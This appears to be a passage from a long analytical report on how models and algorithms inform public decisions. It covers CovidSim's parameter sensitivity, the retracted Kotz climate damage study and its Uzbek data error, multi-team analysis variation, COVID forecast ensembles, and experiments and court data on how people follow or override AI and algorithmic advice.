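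The two published scenarios ranged from 22 to 36 terawatts, but that gap came mainly from different assumptions about economic growth and did not show how easily the mix of fuels could change. Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, published a rebuttal with Hans-Holger Rogner in the same year. Analysts can legitimately use a model like this to check that their assumptions about fuels, costs and growth fit together, provided nobody presents the result as a discovery. The low scenario has also turned out fairly close on total energy use, which is now about 20 terawatts, but only a handful of fast breeder reactors operate worldwide.

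### Nineteen parameters out of 940

CovidSim, a simulation from Imperial College London, places individual people in households, schools and workplaces and simulates an infection spreading between them. The British government relied on it in part in deciding how to respond to COVID-19 in March 2020. The Imperial team's report of 16 March estimated 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nothing was done to stop the spread. For various policies, the report gave a single number of deaths at each reproduction number (how many people one case infects on average) it tested between 2.0 and 2.6, with no probability attached.

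CovidSim has 940 parameters, and trying just two values of each in every combination would take 2⁹⁴⁰ runs. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) therefore narrowed the list to 60 in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, and used a method that concentrates further runs on the parameters found to affect the result most. The output was most sensitive to 19 of them. Up to two-thirds of the variation came from only three: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the delay before cases isolate, and how well social distancing works.

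The model amplified the uncertainty in its inputs by a factor of up to three. If the inputs are typically uncertain by 15%, for example, the predicted deaths could be uncertain by 45%. Some amplification is unavoidable because infections multiply. If cases double every 3 days, one case becomes 1,024 after 30 days. Overestimating the doubling time by 10%, as 3.3 days, almost halves that total to about 545.

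Even when they varied the parameters, Edeling and colleagues found a substantial bias in the model's predictions compared with recorded deaths. They concluded that uncertainty about the model's structure and the policy scenario matters too. Ken Rice and colleagues (2020) offer a partial explanation in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*. They re-ran CovidSim and found that it would have forecast the first wave well with a reproduction number of about 3.5. The highest of the values tried in the Imperial report was 2.6.

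Rice and colleagues also found that the model's advice on schools depended on the period over which deaths were counted. Adding school closures to certain other measures reduced the peak demand for intensive care but increased total deaths, because it postponed infections to a later wave that infected more old people. Their runs assumed that no vaccine would arrive, but vaccination began in Britain in December 2020, so postponing infections was much more beneficial than the runs implied. An official who saw only the predicted deaths with schools open and closed could not have known that the comparison depended on an assumption about vaccines.

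### A climate estimate that depended on Uzbekistan

Climate economists had already seen how much can depend on one assumption. The Stern Review of 2006 advised the British government on the costs of climate change over the next two centuries. According to *When All Models Are Wrong*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the review's team carried out a sensitivity analysis only after the economist William Nordhaus had criticised its discounting, the practice of giving less weight to losses further in the future. A loss of $100 billion a century from now counts as $25 billion today at a discount rate of 1.4% a year, roughly the review's rate, but as $1.2 billion at 4.5%.

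A more recent dispute concerns a damage function, a formula that converts changes in the climate into lost economic output. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), published it in *Nature* in April 2024. They compared economic growth with temperature and rainfall in regions around the world, and allowed a change in climate to affect growth for up to ten years. They projected that incomes in 2049 would be 19% lower than they would be without further climate change, with a likely range of 11% to 29%. If emissions stayed high, the projected loss rose to 62% by 2100, about three times as much as similar earlier studies had found.

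The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, built this formula into its long-term scenarios for testing how climate change might affect banks. NGFS (2024) reported that the projected loss of world output in 2050 had risen from 2–5% to 7–15%, depending on the scenario. In the same overview, the NGFS warned of high uncertainty and included a chart with a very wide confidence interval. But the interval came from the same formula and data, so it couldn't show whether either was wrong.

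In August 2025 *Nature* published *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, a critique by Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025). The Daily Herald reported that they had removed one country at a time from the data and repeated the calculation. The projections barely changed until they removed Uzbekistan. Without it, the projected loss fell from 62% to 23% in 2100 and from 19% to 6% in 2050, according to The Daily Climate's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*. The 6% loss for 2050 is well outside the likely range that Kotz and colleagues had published.

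The data showed Uzbekistan's economy shrinking by nearly 90% in 2000 and some of its regions growing by more than 90% in 2010. World Bank figures cited by the news agency Fergana put the country's annual growth over 40 years between −0.2% and 7.7%. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* attributes the anomalies for 1995–1999 to an incorrect conversion of the data. An error in those years can create a false collapse in 2000. For example, if a steady output of 100 is recorded as 1,000 through 1999 and correctly from 2000, recorded growth in 2000 is −90%.

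A small country can have so much influence because this kind of analysis minimises squared errors. Missing a 90% collapse adds 900 times as much to the total squared error as missing a 3% dip, so the fitting procedure attributes as much of the collapse as it can to Uzbekistan's weather at the time. The formula then applies the resulting weights to every country and accumulates the effects over decades. Checking for this by removing one country at a time requires no new data or rival theory, and the paper's data and code were already public. Even so, *Nature*'s reviewers missed the error, and it ended up in the central banks' scenarios.

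### Regions that move together

A separate critique, by Christof Schötz (2025) in *Matters Arising*, concerned the uncertainty rather than the central figure. Kotz and colleagues had divided countries into an average of about 20 regions each, which gave them far more observations than national data would. Schötz points out that this adds much information only if the regional data don't largely repeat one another. He found that the residuals, the part of each region's growth that the model fails to explain, had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country.

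The formula for averaging correlated errors shows how much this matters. If 20 measurements each have noise of variance s² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

s² × (1 + 19ρ) / 20

With ρ at 0, this is s²/20. With ρ at 0.65, it is about 0.67s², which is what one and a half independent measurements would give. Regression coefficients don't follow this formula exactly, but the problem is the same. The regions share errors, as the county's officers do, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

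Kotz and colleagues had allowed for correlation between different years in the same region, where Schötz found almost none, but had ignored correlation between regions. When Schötz grouped the data to allow for correlation between regions, average temperature no longer had a statistically significant effect on growth. The losses under high and low emissions became clearly distinguishable in 2049 in the original study, but not before 2100 in the corrected version. The data therefore supported the headline figure much less firmly than the published range implied. This doesn't show that the damage is small, since an interval wide enough to include zero also includes very large losses.

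### The retraction and the authors' defence

The authors told Retraction Watch (2025) that they "broadly agree with the issues raised". PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* describes an August 2025 version that corrects the Uzbek data, adds controls to limit the influence of anomalies and accounts for some correlation between regions. The revised estimate of the mid-century loss is 17%, down from 19%. According to *Nature*'s retraction notice, the new likely range is 6% to 31%, and the probability of losses diverging between emission scenarios by 2050 fell from 99% to 90%. The authors accepted that these changes were too large for a correction, and the journal retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK (2025) maintained on their behalf that climate change does substantial economic damage, which outweighs the cost of ambitious action to limit it.

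The small change from 19% to 17% is less reassuring than it looks because the authors corrected Uzbekistan's data and also changed the model. Bearpark and colleagues had removed Uzbekistan and got 6%. Correcting only the data would have shown how much the error mattered, but the 17% depends partly on new controls that the authors chose after seeing the critique. The controls may well be sensible, since the Uzbek figures were plainly faulty and other countries' data may have milder faults. Someone other than the authors still needs to test whether equally sensible controls would also give about 17%.

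Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved his objection because it allowed only for correlation between regions that are close together. The authors replied that the correlations decay with distance. Schötz's own figures for the original model suggest why both sides could believe they were right:

| Average correlation between regions | Less than 1,000 km apart | More than 1,000 km apart |
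|---|---|---|
| In the same country | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| In different countries | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Correlation falls with distance between regions in different countries but doesn't fall at all within a country, presumably because the regions share a currency, a government and a national economy. These figures support Schötz, at least for the original model. A method that treats distant regions of Russia or China as independent would still count much of the same information several times.

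### What the central banks did

The NGFS responded mildly before the retraction, telling users in August 2025 that the paper had received critiques and that its authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". That description was fair for the central estimate but not for the uncertainty, and the revision had not been peer-reviewed.

On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) advised users to bear it in mind when interpreting the scenarios and stressed that scenarios are not forecasts. The retraction affected results that used the new damage function, but mostly not estimates of the cost of cutting emissions. The network promised an updated method in the next set of scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and announced an independent scientific advisory committee. Even if the results are called scenarios, a bank still has to decide whether to prepare for a loss of 5% or 15%.

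In July 2026 NGFS's *From Principles to Practice* (2026) set out plans to assess physical damage better in that next set of scenarios, consider changing the modelling framework for the set after it, and strengthen the governance of scenario work. The new scenarios had not appeared on the NGFS publications page by late October. PIK's researchers have continued to argue that the damage is large. In October 2026 some of them contributed to a review that, according to PIK's *Rising emissions have locked-in future climate impacts* (2026), found that climate change costs more than scientists had previously understood. That review is not the revised version of the retracted paper, which its authors had said they would resubmit.

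In *Climate economics isn't broken*, researchers at the EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, report that their own projections agree with the retracted paper in sign and order of magnitude. Those projections use different data, without the Uzbek error. The agreement is useful evidence that climate change does serious economic harm. It is weaker evidence on whether the NGFS should use 6% or 19%, because two estimates can differ by a factor of three and still have the same order of magnitude. The EDHEC researchers also describe a critique by Hopper, published by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents American banks. Hopper objects to adding up effects over so many years without letting them fade, and prefers a model with fewer years of delayed effects. The banks have an interest in lower estimates, but the objection deserves an answer because the NGFS itself attributed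 most of its increase in losses to these persistent effects.

Climate scientists have criticised the models from the other direction. A report from the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker drew on the opinions of 68 of them, and Common Dreams' *Scientists Warn 'Garbage' Models Underestimate Risk of Economic Collapse From Climate Crisis* (2026) quotes its lead author as saying that economic models systematically underestimate the damage. According to Altiorem's summary, *Recalibrating climate risk*, the report proposes a damage function calibrated to expert judgement and gives 44% to 88% as an example range for damage at 3°C of warming. No modern economy has experienced those conditions, so nobody could measure how much of the experts' error this expert-trained model had copied. Knowing how ice sheets behave doesn't necessarily make someone good at estimating economic output,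 though the scientists may be right that records of ordinary weather can't reveal the effects of a collapsing ice sheet.

*Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a November 2026 working paper by Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, tests such models in a more modest way. Researchers usually project damage by adding the same amount of warming to every day of the year, but this paper lets the warming differ by season. The change lowered projected annual growth in the middle of the century by a further 0.052 percentage points, making the damage about 16% larger than under the usual assumption. Because the paper changes one assumption and reports its effect separately, a central bank can see how much that choice alters the damage estimate.

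### Seventy-three teams with the same data

Whether the figure was 6% or 17% depended on decisions that two competent teams made differently. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) measured how much such decisions matter. They gave 73 teams, 161 researchers in all, the same international survey data and asked them to test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits.

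The teams ran more than 1,200 statistical models. About 58% of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, 25% were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew more than one conclusion, which made 89 in total. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged in 12 that the data could not test it. A minister who had commissioned one team would have received a single answer, with a confidence interval that did not reflect the choices the other 72 teams would have made.

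Breznau and colleagues then recorded more than a hundred of the teams' decisions, such as which countries to include and how to measure immigration. These decisions, together with the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs, explained less than 5% of the variation in the numerical results. Every estimate followed from its team's data and code, so the remaining variation wasn't necessarily random. Some decisions may matter only in combination. Suppose dropping small countries raises the estimate when a team measures immigration as a yearly flow, and lowers it by as much when a team uses the total number of immigrants. Dropping small countries will then seem to have no effect on average across all teams. A reviewer may therefore have an accurate list of a model's assumptions and still be unable to work out how much they changed the result.

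*Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effects* (Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele, 2023) replied to the study that most of its estimates were close to zero. On that reading, the teams largely agreed that immigration has little effect and disagreed about whether small effects were statistically significant. A minister may need to know only that the effect is small. The role of prior beliefs is also less settled than the original study suggested. *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (Borjas and Breznau, 2024) re-analysed the experiment and found that teams in favour of immigration tended to report more positive effects than teams opposed to it.

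The spread between teams' results measures how much those results depend on the analyst, but it doesn't reveal errors the teams share, such as faulty Uzbek figures in a common dataset. Agreement between teams is stronger evidence when they also collected their data separately, which is why the EDHEC projections have some value as evidence despite their imprecision.

### Forecasts that met their outcomes

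Researchers could check the competing answers in these comparisons against what happened only for the epidemic's first wave. Short-term forecasts can be checked on a large scale. Starting in April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which academic researchers ran with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, collected weekly forecasts from dozens of groups. Each group gave a range of probabilities for deaths in each state over the following weeks, and the Hub combined the groups' forecasts into one.

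The combined forecasts had a very good early record. Ray, Wattanachit and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Forecasts of Coronavirus Disease 2019*, checked 2,512 of them from the spring and summer of 2020. At every horizon from one to four weeks, the 95% intervals contained 92% to 96% of the outcomes. The point forecasts were less accurate at longer horizons, but the intervals widened enough to compensate. Few decision-support models in this field have been as well calibrated in real use.

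Single models were much less dependable than the combined forecast. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, compared 27 single models with the combined forecast up to October 2021. About a third did no better than a naive forecast that next week's deaths would be much like last week's. Some of the rest did well in one state or month and badly in another. The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. A health department choosing one model in advance would have had no reliable way to pick the best.

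The Hub's method of combining models helps explain its good calibration. It took the average, and later the median, of the groups' figures at each level of probability. Suppose three models give 95% intervals of 300 to 900 deaths, 600 to 1,000 and 500 to 1,400. The combined interval runs from the median of the lower ends, 500, to the median of the upper ends, 1,000. Adding more models of the same kind wouldn't make it narrower. Treating the models as independent would have narrowed the interval with each added model, and the same mistake helped make the nine combined language models overconfident.

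This method still can't correct an error that most of the models share. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts of cases, which are harder to predict than deaths because deaths follow from infections that have already happened. The combined forecasts again did better than the individual models. But when cases were rising fast in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, and hospitals most needed a warning, fewer than half of the actual case counts fell within the 95% prediction intervals. Most of the models probably extrapolated recent trends, so they missed the start of a wave together.

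The good results also come from short horizons. Cramer and colleagues found that errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead, and the climate formula is used to project 75 years ahead. The Hub's forecasters could correct their models every week, but the economy of 2100 can be observed only once. A governor could reasonably have used the combined forecast to plan hospital staffing for the next two weeks, but not to estimate how many lives closing the schools would save, because the forecast predicted deaths under whatever policy the state went on to adopt.

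## Experiments on people who receive or override a model's advice

A governor with a hospital forecast, or a hotline screener with a risk score, still has to decide whether to act on it. Agencies rely on that person to catch the model's mistakes, and laws increasingly require someone to look for them. Experiments and court records give some idea of how often people catch these mistakes, and how often they replace a good recommendation with a worse decision.

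### Two ways a human check can fail

Most of the worry about human oversight concerns automation bias, which is following a machine's advice when other evidence shows it to be wrong. A screener who rejects correct advice can do as much harm, but this error gets less attention.

Suppose screeners at a child-welfare hotline use a score's advice on whether to visit each of 100 families, and the advice is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20. At first the screeners follow nearly all of the advice. Then a manager warns them that the score is sometimes wrong, and they override it more often. In another version, the manager doesn't warn the screeners but has them phone each family's doctor.

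| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 80 |
| After the warning | 10 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 74 |
| With a call to the doctor | 8 of 20 | 6 of 80 | 86 |

The warning prevented six errors in which screeners would have followed bad advice, but caused twelve in which they rejected good advice. A manager who counted only the first kind of error would call the warning a success. The phone call worked because it helped screeners tell good advice from bad, while the warning mostly made them more suspicious of all advice.

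When there are only two options and the advice is right with probability a, overrides improve decisions only if people are more than a/(1 − a) times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. For a score that is right 80% of the time, that ratio is four. The screeners started at exactly four (they rejected 20% of wrong advice and 5% of right advice), so their overrides left accuracy unchanged. The warning lowered their ratio to two and a half, and the phone call raised it to eight. A score that is right 95% of the time would require a ratio above nineteen, so a better model is harder for a human to improve on. This calculation treats both errors as equally serious, but an agency that fears a missed injury far more than a needless visit would weigh them differently.

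Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which 359 people answered questions with optional help from a chatbot. Those who consulted it followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, so they were about 2.8 times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice. On questions with two options, overriding the chatbot at those rates would produce more correct answers than always following it only if the chatbot were right less than about 73% of the time.

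### Questions that the AI got wrong

People can also decline to answer, which is often the best response when neither they nor the model knows. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to do so. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. They chose details that online text seldom mentions because language models tend to invent such details. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong.

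In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. With those answers available, the share of questions people declined fell from 44% to 3%.

The other three experiments added financial incentives. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

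| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, payment explained once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, reminder at every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, reminder at every question | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
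| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with the AI. On about 18 of every 100 questions, someone who would have been right without the AI was wrong with it, so the drop cannot be explained by people making bad guesses where they would otherwise have said "I don't know". In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale among people who were not paid for accuracy.

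When AI was available, payment raised the share of right answers by only 5 to 7 percentage points, probably because people relied on the advice less. In the two experiments where participants had to request advice, paid participants did so for about 4.5 to 5 of the six questions, compared with more than 5 for unpaid participants. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. In the last experiment, paid participants who saw the advice were wrong on about 79% of the questions, so they lost an average of about 39 cents over the six. Those without AI lost about 4 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

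The researchers picked questions that the AI would get wrong, so the drop in accuracy does not show that AI makes people less accurate in general. With a model that was usually right, accuracy would probably have risen, and fewer refusals would have been an improvement. The experiments also couldn't measure how often people reject correct advice, because the AI gave hardly any. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether refusals fall as far when the advice is usually correct.

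They argue that the fall in refusals cannot reflect sensible reliance on a good tool, because the tool was bad. This seems too strong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered most of the same questions correctly, so a participant had some reason to expect an AI to know the colour of a football kit. The experiments do show convincingly that people often cannot tell when a model has invented a fluent answer. An official who would otherwise have written "we do not know" in a briefing might make the same mistake, though experiments with online volunteers answering film trivia are only indirect evidence of that.

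### Advice that contradicts an earlier answer

AI advice can also lower people's confidence. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld ran an experiment with 440 people, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Each participant had a short conversation with another player, decided how much money to give that player, and predicted how much the other had given in return. Participants rated their confidence, saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI, and made a final prediction. The researchers had scripted the estimate to be higher or lower than the participant's first prediction. Salvador (2026) reports in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* that confidence fell after the advice, and fell further among people who rejected it.

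This may be compatible with the film experiments. Many people there had no answer of their own to a question about a turtle, so the model gave them one. In the money game, everyone had already committed to a prediction before they saw a conflicting one. The tasks differ in other ways, however, and Soleimanof and Neufeld had no group that received no advice, so some of the fall in confidence might have come from asking people to think about the same prediction twice. Lower confidence also does not mean that the final predictions were worse.

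Some participants used the advice selectively. Among those whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of the less confident moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of the more confident. The difference was smaller among those whose confidence was a poor guide. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes reliance as a balance between people's confidence in the system and their confidence in themselves. An overconfident official may therefore reject good advice even from a model they consider accurate.

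Older research, mostly on advice from other people, found that we usually give advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, although averaging the two opinions would have been more accurate. If an officer estimates a district's need at 40 and an equally good adviser says 70, the officer should settle on 55 but will typically choose 50. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* reports similar underuse in two experiments with 89 people and seven artificial advisers. People may therefore follow a model too readily when they have no view of their own and too little when they have one.

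### Reliance that builds up over time

An agency usually tries out a model for a few weeks, when staff may check its advice more carefully than they will a year later. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave people instructions, direct answers, or both. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola writes that people came to rely more on the formats built for speed, especially direct answers, and that this reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors when the chatbot later gave wrong guidance. If an agency's pilot measured only how quickly staff handle cases, direct answers would look better, and the agency would not see that staff later became worse at noticing errors.

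Anku Rani, Valdemar Danry and colleagues at MIT found something similar with news. According to the MIT Media Lab, people who had used AI to help judge news became 15% worse at spotting fake stories without it, although about a quarter of them felt they had improved. MIT News reports that chatbots which asked guiding questions were associated with better unaided detection later, even though they slowed people down at first. A busy benefits office would be tempted to switch off such a chatbot because of the initial delay.

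Morey, Rayo and Woods, who have studied people working with AI in safety-critical jobs since 2020, report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that bad predictions tend to make even experts perform worse. They also cite a 2025 trial by the research group METR in which software developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools may well save developers time, but the trial is a reason not to rely on staff surveys to find out whether a model is helping.

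### Bail judges who overrode the algorithm

Bail judges make the same kind of decision many times, and court records show what the people they release go on to do. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with scores from 1 to 6 for the risks of missing court and of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

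Judges may override an algorithm because they want to release more or fewer people, even if they agree with it about who is riskiest. To set that preference aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how many of the 85% scored as safest would have missed court or been arrested again. Some of those people were in jail, so their behaviour was unknown.

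Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, the researchers filled this gap by using differences between judges. For the defendants below each cut-off on the score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if all the defendants below that cut-off had been released.

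Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been if the judges had kept their release rates but followed the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, a share also reported in the journal version (2025). An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, but this figure is much less certain than the 90%, with a margin of error from about 41% to 97%.

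The averages show how a judge could do worse than chance. The judges released about 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9% of those released, or about 13 people, missed court or were arrested again. Angelova and colleagues estimate that if the judges had released everyone, the rate would have been 14.7%, or about 15 people. So only one or two of the 17 people jailed would have missed court or been rearrested, a lower rate than among those released. The estimate could be off by about two points either way, enough to reverse that comparison, but there is little sign that the judges were jailing the defendants most likely to miss court or be rearrested.

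Most judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. Concern about a different kind of misconduct therefore probably does not explain why the judges did worse.

### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues looked for what explained this, using a low threshold for "better" judges because the estimates for individual judges are noisy. They included everyone with more than about a one-in-ten chance of beating the algorithm.

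These judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest, and for defendants with similar records. The researchers trained a model to copy each group's decisions from the same facts the algorithm used, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had built their predicted judge. The two copies performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. But the better judges outperformed their copy, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. In lens model terms, the better judges' information beyond the recorded cues improved their decisions, and the weaker judges' additional information mostly added error.

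Some of that information is in the reports the judges read. The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which is a good indicator of risk. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which do predict misconduct. They were also 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail, which requires a guess about what a defendant can afford. The better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

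The weaker judges also cut their release rates by 5.6 points over the four shifts after a defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on release. The better judges' rates hardly moved. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

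Years of experience made no measurable difference to whether a judge was in the better group, so an agency could not have picked the better judges by seniority. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group. Past results were more useful, because judges whose misconduct rate was predicted from the first half of their cases to be 1 point higher than the algorithm's had a rate about 0.7 points higher, on average, in the second half. An agency with outcome records could therefore learn roughly whose overrides help. Banning overrides, as Australia did in aged care, also removes the useful ones.

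The 90% figure does not necessarily apply to other officials. These judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything the algorithm had missed. A caseworker who has spent an hour visiting a family at home may have learned much more that an algorithm missed.

Evidence from other professions is mostly discouraging. Angelova and colleagues cite research showing that hiring managers who often overrode a test hired worse recruits, and that many doctors who departed from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. Yet doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit. In 2021 Hemmer and colleagues reviewed 53 articles that compared people alone, an algorithm alone, and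 people with the algorithm's help, and found that people with help did best in only 16.

### Recommendations as cover

Officials may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Kentucky's judges were already receiving risk scores in June 2011, when the state began adding a recommendation not to set money bail for people with low or moderate scores (0 to 13 on a scale that went up to 24, according to the Minneapolis Fed). The scoring method did not change, so the recommendation should have made no difference if judges used the algorithm only for information.

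In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, before and after the change. The recommendation increased lenient decisions in these borderline cases by 30% to 40% (50% in an earlier draft). Albright's explanation is that judges who followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature that wrote it if a released defendant went on to commit a violent crime.

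The data fit this explanation but cannot show the judges' motives. Some judges may simply have understood a plain recommendation better than a score. If Albright is right, though, teaching officials to recognise a model's errors will not always help, because some may see an error and still find it safer to follow the advice.

In the 2024 draft, Albright also found that Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, which widened a racial gap. This was mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation.

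Accountability can make people rely on a model's advice either more or less. Marcoccia and colleagues cite older experiments in which people relied less on automated aids when someone held them accountable for accuracy. In Kentucky, fear of blame seems to have made judges more likely to follow the recommendation. A supervisor who asks for reasons only when staff override a model will probably get fewer overrides, both good and bad. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions would not discourage overrides in the same way.

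### Showing people how uncertain the model is

Displayed confidence helps if it separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the hotline's score is still right for 80 families out of 100 and marks 30 cases as unsure. Screeners decide those 30 themselves and get 70% right, which gives 21 right decisions. If 15 of the score's 20 errors are among the unsure cases, the other 70 cases contain 65 right answers, and the total rises to 86. If the score marks cases at random, only 6 errors are among the unsure cases, the other 70 contain 56 right answers, and the total falls to 77. Both totals assume the same accuracy for the screeners and the model. In practice, screeners may also find the unsure cases harder, which would reduce the gain.

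*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found in a behavioural experiment that people made better decisions when the AI's confidence distinguished better between its right and wrong answers. Several of the language models in Lee's test were at least as confident when wrong as when right, so showing officials those models' confidence could make decisions worse.

Research on displayed confidence is mixed overall. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a multidisciplinary review, describes the benefits of both confidence scores and training as inconsistent. It also mentions that accuracy improved on certain tasks when people had to choose from a set of answers proposed by the system. This restriction prevents some bad overrides, but people cannot choose the right answer if the system has left it out.

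The wording of a warning also matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute report three experiments in a medical setting. In one, they told participants either the AI's accuracy or its risk of error. "Right 75% of the time" and "wrong 25% of the time" contain the same information, but emphasising the risk did more to reduce the influence of the AI's bias. An agency that adopts such a warning should also check how much good advice its staff then reject.

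### Explanations

Spatola cites an analysis by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which concluded that explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when checking the advice is easier than doing the task oneself and when people have a reason to look closely. If a model's advice that a family qualifies for a benefit includes the relevant rule, a clerk can read the rule in a minute. But to check advice that a district needs buses because its residents are isolated, the clerk would have to investigate the district, and the explanation may simply make the advice more persuasive.

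Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) note that explanations can also fail because they are too complex or misleading, or because users know too little about AI to interpret them. The best design probably varies with the task. Kokje and colleagues (2026) studied ways of presenting AI advice to people deciding whether two photographs show the same face, and concluded that no single design suits every use.

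### Judging before seeing the advice

Staff could also record their own judgement before they see the model's, which should make them less likely to accept an invented answer merely because they have none of their own. This is probably a weak remedy on its own, because experiments that compared it with showing the advice from the start found similar gains in accuracy and similar reliance on the advice.

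It has a clearer benefit when an agency wants to combine the two estimates. Suppose an officer and a model each estimate a district's need with a typical error of 10 points, and their errors are independent. The average of their estimates has a typical error of 7.1 points. If the officer sees the model's figure first and moves their own estimate halfway towards it, the average has a typical error of 7.9 points. This loss of accuracy is small, but the gap between the two estimates is also halved, so the agency is less likely to notice a disagreement worth investigating.

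Recording screeners' judgements before they see the model's advice also lets an agency measure both kinds of failure in its own staff. Once it knows the outcomes of a few hundred cases, it can count how often screeners abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice and how often they kept a wrong one despite correct advice. Without that record, the agency can't tell a screener who already agreed with the model from one who deferred to it.

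## What inquiries into failed government models found

Agencies rarely record what their staff thought before they saw a model's advice. If a model causes enough harm, an ombudsman, a royal commission or a panel of scientists may have to use emails, complaints and old data to work out what its developers assumed and who disagreed. Inquiries in Australia and Canada have done this for a formula that sets care funding, a formula that calculated welfare debts, and yearly estimates of cod numbers.

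### A care algorithm that assessors cannot overrule

Since 1 November 2025, Australia's Support at Home programme has paid for services such as cleaning and meals that help older people stay in their homes. An assessor interviews each applicant and fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire about physical, mental and social needs. An algorithm uses the answers to place the person in one of eight funding levels, worth A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A second algorithm sets the person's priority on the waiting list. The assessor cannot change either result.

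In talking points from October 2025, officials said the funding algorithm considers what a person can do, how far their needs are already met, and "compounding factors" that make their case more complicated than similar ones. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) later released the talking points under freedom-of-information law.

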